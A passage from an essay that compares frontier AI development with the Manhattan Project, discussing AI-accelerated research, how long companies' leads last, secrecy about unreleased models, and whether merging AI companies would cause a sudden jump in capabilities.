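But OpenAI's models kept improving during those two years, because developers can also improve a model after pretraining through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of his examples. Three successive Claude models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index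 of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. According to the same report, METR found no acceleration in capabilities to match the acceleration in loss. Because developers had two ways to make progress, a stall and then a leap in pretraining hardly showed in the finished models.

#### Research that speeds itself up

AI research done by AI is the better candidate for a critical mass. METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and saw nothing that would stop the speedup from growing.

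In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by moving their forecasts earlier. They now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather keep the AIs that do its research than the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in a comment on METR's report. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started using reinforcement learning to make them reason at length. Anthropic's models had the same speedup in late 2025. Each company's models sped up once, so Anthropic may just have adopted the same technique later. This fits the public record well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also links the 2024 speedup to reasoning models. However, METR saw internal evidence that outsiders have not, so the public record can't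 show whether this explanation is right.

Even if AI did cause the doubling, Anthropic may not have passed a threshold. A pile multiplies neutrons before it reaches criticality. If each neutron produces half a new one on average, every neutron from an outside source leads to a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, for a total of two. The pile has doubled the number of neutrons, but the reaction still dies out once the source is removed. In the same way, AI could double the speed of human research and still depend on the humans.

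Crossing the threshold would also not determine how far AI would advance. Nobody knows what AI's equivalent of the energy in a nucleus would be, so this threshold is a better argument for a sudden speedup than for a jump of any particular size.

### How long a lead lasts

The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, and no AI company has kept a comparable lead. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI overtook the others after its 2024 speedup, and Anthropic then passed it within about two years.

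The leading AI companies have stronger models than the ones they have released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI's figures also included an unreleased model from November, so at least two companies were withholding stronger models at the same time.

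On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. The announcement is the clearest sign yet of how close the two companies are in capability. Only one project could have tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, but at least two companies had models capable of this discovery in 2026.

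The companies did not publish the dates of the two discoveries, so one company may have been months ahead. A shared result in mathematics is also weaker evidence than two factories would be, since several physicists independently thought of the chain reaction in 1939 but only one country built plants. Still, both companies had the very expensive models that these discoveries required.

The episode also weakens Tabarrok's comparison with electricity. He expected AI to need secret tools and knowledge before it had military value, but tests of new models revealed something the companies considered serious enough to report to the government before anyone else.

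A lead of a few months could matter more than it did in 1945. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-month lead means a horizon about three times as long, and a four-year lead would mean one about 10,000 times as long. The United States needed years to turn its atomic lead into a large arsenal, while a company can run many copies of a new model as soon as it has the chips.

### Would merging the companies make a jump larger?

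The best argument that a merged AI project would produce a jump in progress starts with computing power. The project would have four or five times as much as the largest company, and some algorithms help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Pooling computing power could therefore bring more than a year's progress at once, although Davidson doesn't discuss mergers.

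Secrecy would probably have a bigger effect on how the jump looked. Companies now release models every few months to earn money, but a national project might release nothing. If it kept its models secret for two years while progress continued at the current pace, time horizons would double six to seven times, and outsiders would suddenly see a model with a horizon about 100 times as long. People inside the project would have seen steady progress, as the people at Oak Ridge did when their stock of enriched uranium grew from grams to kilograms.

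Secrecy already limits what outsiders can see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A project with military secrets would presumably publish even less.

The best case against a larger jump is that AI can earn money at every step. A tenth of a critical mass was worthless, and no government could sell early bombs to pay for better ones. But customers will buy a model that does an hour's work even if next year's will do a week's. Several companies compete for those customers, so at least one has a reason to take each step as soon as it is possible. This argument for smooth progress fits AI much better than it fits explosives. Rivals also copy what works. Reinforcement learning for reasoning spread from OpenAI to Anthropic in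 about a year, without a merger or, as far as anyone knows, espionage like Klaus Fuchs's.

Merging the AI companies could even slow progress. Groves built several enrichment plants because his advisers kept favoring different methods, and the companies now provide similar insurance against one approach failing, without intending to. When OpenAI's pretraining stalled, the rest of the industry could keep going. A national project could run rival teams too, as Groves did, but it would have to fund the duplication deliberately. It would also risk losing private investors who expect a profit.

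A concentrated AI project probably would not produce a similar jump in what AI can do, but outsiders would probably see one. Secrecy makes this apparent jump important, because governments and rivals would have to react to what they saw.

### If, then

Which lesson applies depends on facts about AI that nobody has established:

- If AI keeps improving in steps that customers will pay for, merging the American developers would mainly bring later models forward, by about a year on Berg and Ho's figures.
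- If some important ability appears only above an amount of computing that no single company can afford, a merged project could reach it alone and hold it for as long as rivals lacked the chips. This would be the closest match to 1945, and nothing in the record through December 2026 shows that such an ability exists.
- If AI research passes a point where it speeds itself up without human help, the size of the leading project at that moment would matter much more than its size a few years earlier, and a lead of months could grow instead of shrinking.
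- If a national project stopped releasing models, other countries would have to treat a large hidden advance as possible even when there was none. Britain and the United States feared a German bomb in this way for years after Germany had stopped trying to build one.
- If spies can copy a finished model, a merger would give them one target instead of several. Fuchs's notes still left the Soviet Union four years of building to do, but a thief with a copy of a model would need only the chips to run it.
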